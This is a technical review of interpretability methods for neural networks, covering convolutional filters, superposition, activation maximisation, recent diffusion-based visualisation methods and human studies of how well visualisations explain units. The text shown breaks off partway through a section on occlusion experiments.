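# Visualising convolutional filters and discovering concepts in neural networks without labels

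## Filters, activation vectors and concepts: what the two kinds of method look for

A convolutional neural network is a program, mostly used on images, whose layers consist largely of filters. Filters are small grids of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs are accurate. Nothing in the trained network records what these numbers are for, so interpretability research tries to work that out afterwards. Two kinds of method do this using a layer's responses to its inputs. Feature visualisation synthesises an input that strongly activates one chosen part of the network, for a person to inspect. Unsupervised concept discovery automatically groups or decomposes the responses of a whole layer, without concept labels or a predefined word list. Researchers hope that each resulting group or component matches a *concept*, a property of inputs that people can recognise and name, such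 as "striped" or "car wheel".

### From a filter to an activation matrix

Course slides at Hacettepe University give the example of a filter of 5 × 5 pixels by 3 colour values, placed over one corner of a 32 × 32 pixel colour image. The window under the filter holds 75 numbers. The computer multiplies each number by the filter's weight at the same position, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias. The sum is large when the light, dark and coloured parts of the window match the filter's weights. (Deep-learning authors call this operation convolution. Strictly, it is cross-correlation, but ESIEE's *Convolutional Networks* points out that the difference has little practical consequence when training sets the weights.) The filter then moves one pixel and the calculation repeats. The filter fits in 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 positions in each direction, so it yields a 28 × 28 grid of responses,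 its *feature map*.

One filter is not much use alone, so a layer has many. In an example from University of Michigan slides, a layer has 200 filters and outputs a stack of 200 feature maps, or channels. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then usually sets negative responses to zero. The next layer's filters run over all 200 channels at once, so they combine the first layer's responses rather than the colours in the image. After several layers the combinations can be elaborate. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector with strong weights for wheels at the bottom of its input area and for car windows at the top.

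Here, a *unit* is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of another kind of layer. Some authors use "neuron" only for a channel at one position of the grid. For most purposes, the channel is the more natural choice, because the same weights produce its response at every position.

The values of all d channels at one position in the stack form a list of d numbers, the *activation vector* at that position, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. Writing n of these vectors as rows gives the *activation matrix* A, with n rows and d columns. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the image classifier GoogLeNet, whose layer "4e" (mixed4e in interpretability papers) outputs a 14 × 14 grid with 832 channels. One image therefore contributes 196 rows of 832 numbers, and a thousand images contribute 196,000 rows. Graziani, O'Mahony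 and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, shrink the matrix by averaging each channel over all positions, which leaves one row per image and discards where in the image the responses occurred.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have no sliding filters after the input stage, but their activations can be arranged in the same kind of matrix. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into patches and gave the sequence of patches to a transformer like the words of a sentence. Each patch has its own vector at every layer, as each word token does in a language model, so the matrix has one row per patch or token. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) record 261 vectors of 768 numbers per image for DINOv2-B, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled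 images. A few of these vectors belong to auxiliary tokens that don't represent patches.

Each column of A holds one unit's responses to everything in the data, and each row holds the whole layer's response at one place. A *direction* is a weighted combination of columns, and a single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight. A *feature* is any unit, direction or region of activation space that responds to some property of the input, whether or not people have a name for it.

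Individual columns are more meaningful in some networks than in others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that an activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with units. No such function singles out the columns in a transformer's main data stream, the residual stream. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the following weights, and the model would produce the same outputs with entirely different columns. Column 55 may therefore not respond to anything interesting on its own, although the matrix as a whole is as informative as before.

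### Three different questions

To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher picks the unit, then synthesises an image that activates it or searches the data for images that do. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues for synthesis on the grounds that optimising the image separates what causes the unit's response from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Both methods produce images, so a person still has to say what the images have in common, for each of the 832 units in the layer.

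Some methods start from a concept and test whether the network encodes it. The researcher collects examples of, say, stripes, and checks whether some unit or direction responds to them. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that such methods test only the concepts a researcher chooses. They argue that someone must supply hand-labelled examples for every concept, that the possible concepts are unlimited, and that people may fail to think of the one that matters. Graziani and colleagues treat this last problem as a case of experimenter bias, and add that the relevant concepts in biology or chemistry may be hard to define. The course notes *Sparse Autoencoders* borrow terms from statistics and call these methods confirmatory rather than exploratory.

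*Which concepts does the network encode?* Only this question requires unsupervised concept discovery, which takes the activation matrix A and returns a list of *candidate concepts*. They are called candidates because nobody has yet checked whether people recognise them. Some methods cluster the rows of A by similarity, and others factorise A. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) argues that most methods of both kinds amount to approximating A as a product ZD, and differ only in the constraints they place on Z and D. The rows of D are the candidate concepts, and Z records how much of each candidate every row of A contains.

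*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), which covers networks built to be explainable from the start, says that labels give precise control over the concepts. Working without labels allows new concepts to be discovered, but nobody controls which ones emerge, so the survey considers the results less trustworthy. The same seems true of methods that analyse a finished network. Someone who tests for stripes at least knows that the test was about stripes, whereas a candidate concept found without labels is a vector of numbers, and any name given to it needs separate evidence.

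### The gap around 2017

Early researchers in visualisation also looked at directions other than single units. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often look interpretable too, though less often than single units do. The difficulty was choosing among infinitely many directions. The article says that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether especially meaningful ones exist. Methods that started from labelled concepts could find directions only for the concepts on their list. No method that worked on any network architecture automatically grouped features into discrete, human-recognisable concepts. There were partial precedents, including work by Wei and colleagues that clustered the activations of a known class to bring out its different facets, but these started from a class that was already named.

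"Discrete" means that the output is a list of separate items that one can count, name and inspect individually. It can also mean, more strictly, that every row of the matrix belongs to exactly one item. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) counts that restriction as a weakness of clustering, since an image patch can easily contain two things. It is also uncertain whether networks divide their responses into separate items at all. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied come in families. Each member responds to a slightly different orientation, and together they cover the full circle, so a family could be counted as one concept or as a dozen. Fel and colleagues propose that concepts in DINOv2 may be regions around typical examples, with each activation vector a sum of blends between such examples. If so, a list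 of directions would be a useful simplification at best.

Ghorbani and colleagues offer two working requirements for calling a concept "human-recognisable". The first is meaningfulness: an example of the concept should mean something by itself, and different people should give it similar meanings. The second is coherency: examples of one concept should look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. A group can meet both and still fail their third requirement, importance, which is that the network's prediction depends on the concept. Recognising a concept can also take effort. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by units that respond to fine detail on one side of the window and smooth texture on the other. They later regarded these as a simple and natural cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background, yet hardly anyone would have put "high-low frequency boundary"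 on a list of concepts beforehand. Some features may never be recognisable to humans. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) argue for defining features without reference to human understanding, because the patterns a network relies on need not match human concepts.

"Across architectures" has two meanings that are easily confused. In the weaker sense, the same procedure runs on any network that yields an activation matrix, as Graziani and colleagues claim for their method. This became realistic once people described concept discovery in terms of a matrix. In the stronger sense, a concept from one network must be identified as the same concept in another, and *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* notes that earlier concept-based methods had worked on one model at a time. Matching concepts this way also depends on whether networks have concepts in common. In 2020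 Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in four convolutional architectures (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and a residual network), but they called their evidence anecdotal, and it covered only a couple of low-level features.

### One unit, several concepts

Discovery methods are needed largely because some units respond to more than one concept, so a researcher cannot simply visualise each unit and name it. The standard example is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in GoogLeNet. *Feature Visualization* synthesised several images for this unit, using an objective that rewards differences between the images, and obtained cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues, returning to the same unit, list cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the idea that some subtle property common to cats and cars could explain the responses, since the synthesised images contain whiskers and eyes, furry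 legs and shiny car fronts as distinct elements. The two descriptions differ slightly about foxes and legs, which shows that naming a unit involves human judgement even when the pictures are good.

A unit that responds to several unrelated properties is *polysemantic*. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the layer represents more features than it has units. This is possible because, although a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 whose inner product is 0.1. When only the first is present, at full strength, a reading along the second direction gives 0.1 instead of 0. A later ReLU with a slightly negative bias can remove this error, called *interference*, provided that not too many features are present together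 and their errors do not add up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore states that superposition requires sparse features, with only a small subset active on any one input, and a network that tolerates some interference.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x lists five features of unequal importance. A matrix W compresses them to two numbers, h = Wx, and the network estimates the input as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged and b is a bias. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance. When all features are usually present, the network represents only the two most important, in directions at right angles to each other. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, it represents four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it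 represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon. They write that it is very unclear what carries over from such toy models to real networks.

Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in layer mixed4c of GoogLeNet, and found that the next layer spreads the car feature over a number of units that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs one layer earlier, so difficulty in telling them apart did not force the mixture. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one circuit in one network.

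Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) warns against equating the two. According to Bereska and Gavves, features may happen to lie along directions that don't coincide with units, or noise during training (such as dropout, which switches units off at random) may encourage the network to spread one feature over several units. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that random starting weights can produce polysemantic units even when there are more units than features. The cause affects the choice of method, because d directions are enough to describe features that are merely rotated away from the units, while under superposition a method has to look for more than d.

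### A toy layer

An invented layer with three channels makes these distinctions concrete. It has responded to five image patches:

| Patch | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P1, cat face | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| P2, faint cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P3, car body | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| P4, faint car body | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P5, cat on a car | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The activation matrix A is the 5 × 3 block of numbers. Each row is a weighted sum of two directions, a cat direction (1, 1, 0) and a car direction (0, 1, 1). P1 is twice the cat direction and P2 is equal to it, so they differ only in length. The same is true of P3 and P4 for the car direction. P5 combines both directions, 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 4, 2).

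Channel 2 responds to both cats and cars, like a simpler version of unit 55. A researcher who looks only at its strongest example, P5, may conclude that it detects cats on cars. Checking the next two examples, P1 and P3, which tie at 2, would correct this mistake. A researcher who asks whether the layer encodes "cat" can label P1, P2 and P5 as cats and will find that channel 1 separates them perfectly from the rest. An unsupervised method receives only the fifteen numbers, without the patch names, and to succeed it would have to return something close to the two directions.

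This layer is polysemantic but not in superposition, since it has two concepts and three channels. In Elhage and colleagues' test, the feature directions are the columns of a matrix W, and the representation is in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse. Here WᵀW has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and determinant 3, so it is invertible. The off-diagonal 1 shows that the cat and car directions overlap (they are 60 degrees apart), because both use channel 2. Two more concepts would put four directions in a three-dimensional space. WᵀW would then have no inverse, and no linear readout could recover all four strengths from every possible row.

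## Making pictures of what one unit responds to

In the 1950s the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, use this experiment as the model for studying units in artificial networks. Artificial units are much easier to study because a researcher can read their weights, test them on a million images and calculate how each pixel affects their response. The simplest methods for picturing what a unit responds to display something that already exists, such as a filter's weights or a photograph, and the most complex ones generate an image from noise.

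### Weights and image patches

A first-layer filter has one weight for each colour channel of each pixel it covers, so one can display the weights as a small colour image. The unit's response is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Among all patches with the same norm (overall strength), the one that maximises this sum is therefore proportional to the filter, as *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) points out. For networks trained on natural images, the pictures often show edges at different angles.

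These plots can also expose design faults. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) plotted the first layer of AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They found filters for very coarse and very fine patterns, but few for patterns in between. They shrank the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and moved them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4, and classification improved.

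From the second layer onwards, the inputs are no longer colours, so the weights cannot be printed this way. One early workaround was to add up the first-layer pictures in proportion to the second-layer weights. Erhan and colleagues object that this ignores the nonlinear step between the layers, and that keeping only the strongest connections can mislead.

Collecting image patches shows what a unit responds to without examining its weights. The researcher runs a dataset through the network, notes where the unit responds most strongly, and crops out its *receptive field*, the part of the image that can affect the response at that position. In deep layers this crop is large. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) gives the sizes for a 16-layer VGG network with images 224 pixels wide. The receptive field is 60 pixels wide in the eighth convolutional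 layer and 196 in the last, nearly the width of the image. If the photograph shows a bird on a branch, as in an example from Nguyen and colleagues, it is unclear which of the two the unit responds to.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) uses a narrower crop. It enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the image, blurs it and keeps the values above a threshold. It then crops the image to the largest connected region and darkens the less active areas. The method also works for transformers. The crop can separate a bird from a distant branch, but probably not from the branch it is gripping.

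People commonly look at a unit's nine strongest patches. In the toy layer, the top three were enough to show that channel 2 responds to both cats and cars. But if the data had contained nine patches like P5, none of the top nine would have shown a cat or a car alone.

### Projecting activations back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show which structures within a patch had caused the response. They attached a *deconvolutional network* to the trained network, which applies the same operations in reverse and learns nothing itself. One of these operations is max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a feature map. The procedure is as follows:

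1. Run an image through the network and record, for every pooling window, where the largest value was. These records are the *switches*.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position recorded by its switch, with zeros around it. If a window contained 1, 5, 0 and 3, pooling passed on the 5, and unpooling returns it to its original place.
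4. Rectify: set negative values to zero, because the network's own feature maps contain no negative values.
5. Filter with the transposed filters, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally. Each value then adds a copy of its original filter, multiplied by that value, to the maps below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the result is an image.

Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest activations of each unit they displayed. The nine patches for one unit in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the unit responded to grass in the background. In general, layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, and layer 4 to more specific things such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. In layer 5, some units responded to whole objects in varying poses.

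To check the projections, they moved a grey square across the image and recorded the unit's feature map. Activity in the map fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. This is decent evidence that the projections show what caused the response, although the published figure covers only three images.

The switches come from a particular image, so the projection resembles part of that image and can't show anything absent from it. The survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) therefore classes deconvolution as a way of explaining an input image, unlike methods that explain the unit.

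#### Pictures of a whole layer

Yu and colleagues complained that existing methods mostly showed one filter at a time. They skipped step 2 and projected all of a layer's activations back at once, which shows how much of the image the layer retains. Background gradually disappeared in the higher layers, and VGG removed more of it than the shallower AlexNet. For one photograph labelled "mousetrap", the last layer kept mainly the head of a mouse. Yu and colleagues attribute this to mice and mousetraps often appearing together in the images.

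Yu and colleagues also arranged patches on a map using t-SNE, an algorithm that places points with similar activation vectors close together in two dimensions. In VGG's last convolutional layer, cars, insects and dogs' faces each had their own area. In the eighth, nearby patches shared textures or simple shapes, such as fur, water or slanting lines. This comes close to concept discovery, since it uses the whole activation vector and no labels. But t-SNE supplies only positions, not boundaries between groups, and the researchers themselves described what the patches in the enlarged areas had in common.

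### Synthesising an input by gradient ascent

Real images limit all these methods to what somebody has photographed. Erhan and colleagues saw no need for this restriction. They treated the image x as the unknown in an optimisation problem and looked for

x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where a(x) is the unit's activation and ρ fixes the norm of the image. Without such a limit, one could often increase the activation just by raising the contrast. They called this *activation maximisation*, and many later authors call it feature visualisation. Starting with random pixels, they calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect a(x), changed the pixels accordingly, rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising much. The calculation is the same backpropagation that trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed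 and the image changes.

Their networks were small and not convolutional, and their data were handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. They also tested each pattern on the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to the class outputs of convolutional image classifiers.

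Later work usually replaces the fixed norm with a *regulariser* R(x), a penalty for images that look unnatural:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With step sizes ε₁ and ε₂, where ε₂ includes λ, each update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ − ε₂ ∂R(xₜ)/∂xₜ.

The term a(x) can stand for any response that one can differentiate. *Feature Visualization* lists the usual choices:

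| Objective | What the computer maximises |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's response at one position |
| Channel | One channel's response over all positions |
| Layer (DeepDream) | The squared responses of all channels at all positions |
| Class logit | The score for a class before the final softmax |
| Class probability | The probability of that class after the softmax |

The DeepDream objective squares each response r. The derivative of r² is 2r, so the strongest responses get the largest push. If the starting image is a photograph, the procedure exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to in it. One can also maximise the response along a direction in activation space instead of the response of a single unit. *Feature Visualization* added a unit for "black and white" to one for "mosaic" and obtained a black and white mosaic.

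The last two objectives differ because softmax divides the exponential of one class's score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The computer can therefore raise the probability of "hartebeest" by removing evidence for other animals, without adding much evidence for a hartebeest. *Feature Visualization* obtained better images from the logits. Nguyen and colleagues favour the probability, because maximising the hartebeest score alone is also likely to activate the unit for impalas, which look similar, and so would not show what is special about the chosen unit. The better choice seems to depend on whether one wants to know everything that activates a unit or what distinguishes it from similar units.

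### Why plain ascent produces noise

Without a regulariser, the result is usually an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activates the unit very strongly. One reason is that an image contains so many values, 150,528 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. If each value changes slightly in whichever direction increases the activation, the effects add up, while the image looks almost the same. *Adversarial examples*, images with small alterations that make a network misclassify them, work in a closely related way.

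The network's structure also adds regular patterns to the pictures. Suppose a 3 × 3 filter moves two pixels at a time. Along each row, its windows cover pixels alternately once and twice, so in two dimensions some pixels contribute to one window and others to two or four. Backpropagation gives the pixels that contribute to more windows larger gradients, in a checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the explanation, but says the patterns are not fully understood.

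**Frequency penalties** suppress fine detail directly. Total variation, for example, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step also works, even if the smoothing operation has no derivative, because it just replaces xₜ in the update with a slightly smoother version r(xₜ). Both approaches weaken edges, which are fine detail too. A bilateral filter helps somewhat because it smooths flat areas while preserving edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularisers to get clearer images.

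**Random transformations** shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. A pattern that depends on the exact alignment of pixels no longer activates the unit after a small shift, but a recognisable shape such as a dog's ear still can. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees, scale changes of up to 5 per cent and a second shift of up to 8 pixels, over 2,560 steps. These settings were found by trial and error, and another network may need different ones.

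Both remedies improve small areas of the image more than its overall composition. An image for "bell pepper" may show shiny green fragments scattered about instead of one pepper. **Learned priors** address this by restricting the search to images that a second network can produce. Nguyen and his co-authors trained a generator G to turn a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and then optimised the code instead of the pixels:

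h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

The images had more natural colours and coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues also ask whether the classifier learned what a whole pepper looks like or only its green skin. The generator makes this harder to answer because it was trained to produce images that look like photographs, so a complete pepper in the result may reflect the generator's training rather than the classifier's.

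**The Fourier parameterisation** brings in no second network. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples, each with a strength and a position. Instead of changing pixels, the computer changes the coefficients z of these waves:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse transform, and w multiplies each coefficient by a weight that is larger for coarse waves. With ordinary gradient steps, the weight applies twice, once when the gradient passes back to z and again when z becomes an image. A wave with ten times the weight therefore changes a hundred times as much for the same pixel gradient. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient consistently favours them, but they no longer appear first. *Feature Visualization* applied a similar correction to colours, whose values are correlated in natural images. It reports much better images but leaves open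 whether the change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also leads to different solutions.

### Several facets of one unit

Erhan and colleagues took the agreement between their nine starts as a sign that each unit had one dominant pattern. Nguyen and colleagues note that in later, larger networks, different random starts still often lead to similar images, even for units that clearly respond to several kinds of input, such as both human and lion faces. They call these kinds of input *facets*. Evidently random starts can agree because one facet is easy to reach from noise, so agreement doesn't show that a unit has only one.

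According to *Feature Visualization*, Wei and colleagues (2015) clustered a class's activations and optimised an image for the centre of each cluster. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) instead divided training images into groups, averaged the images in each group and started gradient ascent from each average. *Feature Visualization* says this had limited success.

The article's own method synthesises several images together and rewards them for being different. Let A be the activation matrix of one image. Its *Gram matrix* is G = AᵀA, with entries

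Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Aₚᵢ Aₚⱼ,

where p runs over the positions. An entry is large when channels i and j respond strongly at the same positions. The sum discards the positions themselves, so moving a cat to the other side of the picture counts for little, while replacing it with a car counts for a lot. The diversity term compares the Gram matrices of every pair of images a and b:

C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} vec(Gₐ)·vec(G_b) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

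Here vec turns a matrix into one long list, and the fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists. The computer maximises the activation together with C multiplied by a weight.

In the toy layer, this weight determines which images the method returns. Suppose we can synthesise only the five patches, each with a single position, and must choose two for channel 2, with repeats allowed. Choosing P5 twice gives a total activation of 8 and a similarity of 1. Each pair counts twice in the sum, so C = −2. The cat P1 and the car P3 give a total activation of only 4, but the similarity of their Gram matrices is 0.25, so C = −0.5. With a weight of μ, the totals are 8 − 2μ and 4 − 0.5μ. The method therefore returns two cats on cars when μ is below 8/3, and a separate cat and car when μ is above 8/3. There is no independent reason to prefer one value of μ over another.

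In GoogLeNet, the diversity term corrected at least one plausible misreading. It suggested that unit 143 of layer mixed4a detects fur texture rather than the tops of dogs' heads. The unit's ordinary image has eyes and downward curves, but some of the diverse images have no eyes and one has upward curves. Photographs broadly supported the fur reading, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. However, the term can also introduce irrelevant features, such as extra eyes, and it doesn't necessarily divide a unit's facets sensibly. For a unit that responds to balls, one might want footballs in one image and golf balls in another, but the term only requires the images to be different. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that methods that start from real data, such as Wei's, can separate facets more naturally.

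### Deeper networks and transformers

The Fourier method worked well on GoogLeNet and VGG but poorly on newer networks. To find out why, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used a vision transformer to synthesise images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the strengths of the waves in them. The images had far more fine detail than natural photographs, unlike images from older networks such as VGG. Adding more random transformations did not solve the problem.

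Their method, MACO, removes this freedom. It writes each Fourier coefficient as r·exp(iφ), where the magnitude r is the strength of a wave and the phase φ is its position. MACO fixes every r at its average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ))))]

E is the average over random transformations τ. MACO needs only two kinds, cropping and added noise. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so an image can still show recognisable objects when its magnitudes are fixed. MACO optimises half as many values and doesn't need a penalty weight λ.

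Fel and colleagues compared the two methods by showing their class images to six other classifiers. For FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the other classifiers recognised 64 to 96 per cent of MACO's images and 25 to 61 per cent of those from the Fourier method. This test only covers class outputs, because units in the middle of a network have no correct label, so it is weaker evidence about individual units. The constraint also lowers activation. When the researchers removed MACO's cropping, noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less natural. They acknowledge that a faithful picture may sometimes need an unnatural spectrum, for instance to reveal that a network relies on a spurious feature. A unit that responds to fine regular stripes would be hard to picture with MACO, because the method cannot put extra energy into the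 matching waves.

For a transformer, one must also decide what counts as a unit. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, treated one position in every patch's activation vector as a channel, combined its values over all patches, and ran Fourier gradient ascent on the result. They applied this procedure to three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16. In the transformer's first two layers, they found dots, lines and stripes, and by layer 5 they found more complex, globally organised patterns. The transformer's class images were more diffuse than those of the convolutional networks, which they attribute to its reliance on connections between distant patches. But they compared the images by eye and used essentially the parameterisation that Fel and colleagues found to work poorly on transformers, so the blurriness may come from the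 method. At least for channels in the middle layers, it may also arise because a single channel need not represent anything meaningful.

### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Much recent work visualises directions found by a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. This work also uses diffusion models, image generators that turn noise into a picture over many steps.

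*DEXTER* (2025) learns a text prompt for the generator Stable Diffusion so that the resulting image strongly activates the chosen units. For a unit inside the network it maximises the activation nᵢ, and for a class output it maximises log nᵢ. The prompt keeps the images realistic but restricts them to what words can specify. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that text prompts are a poor fit for features inside a network, many of which have no good verbal description.

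They also question whether one should look for a maximum at all, because the image that activates a feature most may be very unlike the images that normally activate it. Instead of one best image, they look for a whole distribution q of images. It should stay as close as possible to the distribution p of natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while its average activation reaches a chosen level. The solution is

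q(x) = p(x)·exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where s(x) is the feature's activation, β controls the emphasis on strong activations, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the toy layer, let all five patches be equally common and set β = 0.5. Channel 2 then yields P5 in 46 per cent of samples, P1 and P3 in 17 per cent each, and the faint patches P2 and P4 in 10 per cent each. Cats and cars now appear separately without a diversity term. As β increases, P5 takes over, which is the result of ordinary activation maximisation.

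Nobody can calculate q exactly for real images, so EnergyDPS samples from it approximately. At each step, a diffusion model, which needs no retraining, estimates what the finished picture will look like. EnergyDPS passes this estimate through the network under study, computes the gradient of the feature's activation and shifts the unfinished picture slightly in that direction.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features from a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image network. They adjusted the methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two language models then rated how clearly each set of four images expressed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced it. On a scale from 1 to 4, the human average was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, another method that works through prompts. The difference is large, but it comes from a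 small test by the method's inventors on one layer of one network. They also left out VITAL, a 2025 method that they class with MACO. Matching the activations answers part of the old worry about learned priors, because the images do activate the feature. It doesn't show which details matter to the feature and which the diffusion model added, and Zhou and colleagues accept that their method may miss evidence that looks unnatural. EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more memory than ordinary optimisation.

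Other recent methods have somewhat different aims. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside diffusion models themselves. It chooses one step of the generation process, optimises the compressed code from which the model draws an image, and decodes the result. To find a good starting point, it first generates an image while strengthening the feature. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, avoid optimising each image separately. Their model, Vis-Lens, combines a diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into codes. Vis-Lens arranges these codes according to the activations of network units or brain regions, so that changing a code directly produces an image the unit or region responds to strongly. They report stronger effects on activation and more realistic images than a recent competing method. These papers study different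 networks and compare against different baselines, so their results don't yet show which method is best. MACO still seems a reasonable choice for someone who wants to avoid a learned prior.

Even with better images, a person still has to compare them to find the concepts that channels share. In the toy layer, good pictures would show a cat for channel 1, a car for channel 3 and both for channel 2, and a viewer would have to notice that channels 1 and 2 share the cat concept. GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer has 832 channels, which gives 345,696 pairs to compare, and none of these methods compares them.

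## How much the pictures tell people about a unit

A picture of a unit is useful only if people can learn from it what the unit does. Researchers test this by asking people to predict the unit's response to photographs, with and without the pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the difference *explanation utility*:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

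Activation maximisation dates from 2009, but the first such test on units inside a network, rather than on class outputs, seems to have come only in 2020.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people two photographs, one that activated a chosen unit of GoogLeNet very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. People had to pick the strong one, so guessing would succeed half the time. For reference, they also saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These were either synthetic images made with the Fourier method of *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet.

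The first experiment tested ten people who knew convolutional networks on 45 units from nine layers. Without references, they were close to chance. They chose correctly in 82 ± 4 per cent of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2 per cent with photographs (the margins are two standard errors). With photographs they were also more confident and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to work better.

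The gap was wider in a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units. Participants scored 72 ± 4 per cent with synthetic references and 91 ± 3 per cent with photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating image, they scored 64 ± 5 and 73 ± 4 per cent respectively. The 13 participants without expertise did about as well as the experts.

Critics had suspected that published visualisations look good because researchers pick the best units. The first experiment therefore included nine units hand-picked for being interpretable. People did only slightly better on these than on random units. The difference was not significant, but nine units are too few to rule out a modest effect. Some participants found the synthetic images intuitive, while a few called them exhausting to understand.

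Photographs may have an unfair advantage over synthetic images because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want explanations of how units behave on natural images. That seems fair, but a participant could succeed by matching one grassy field to another without knowing whether the unit responds to the grass or to the cows. Synthetic images were supposed to separate the two, and this experiment did not test whether they do.

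### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. Among all positions for the square, they kept the one that left the activation highest and the one that left it lowest. Participants saw both versions and had to choose the one that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, someone who has learned this from the pictures should know that covering the dog's back lowers the activation only slightly.

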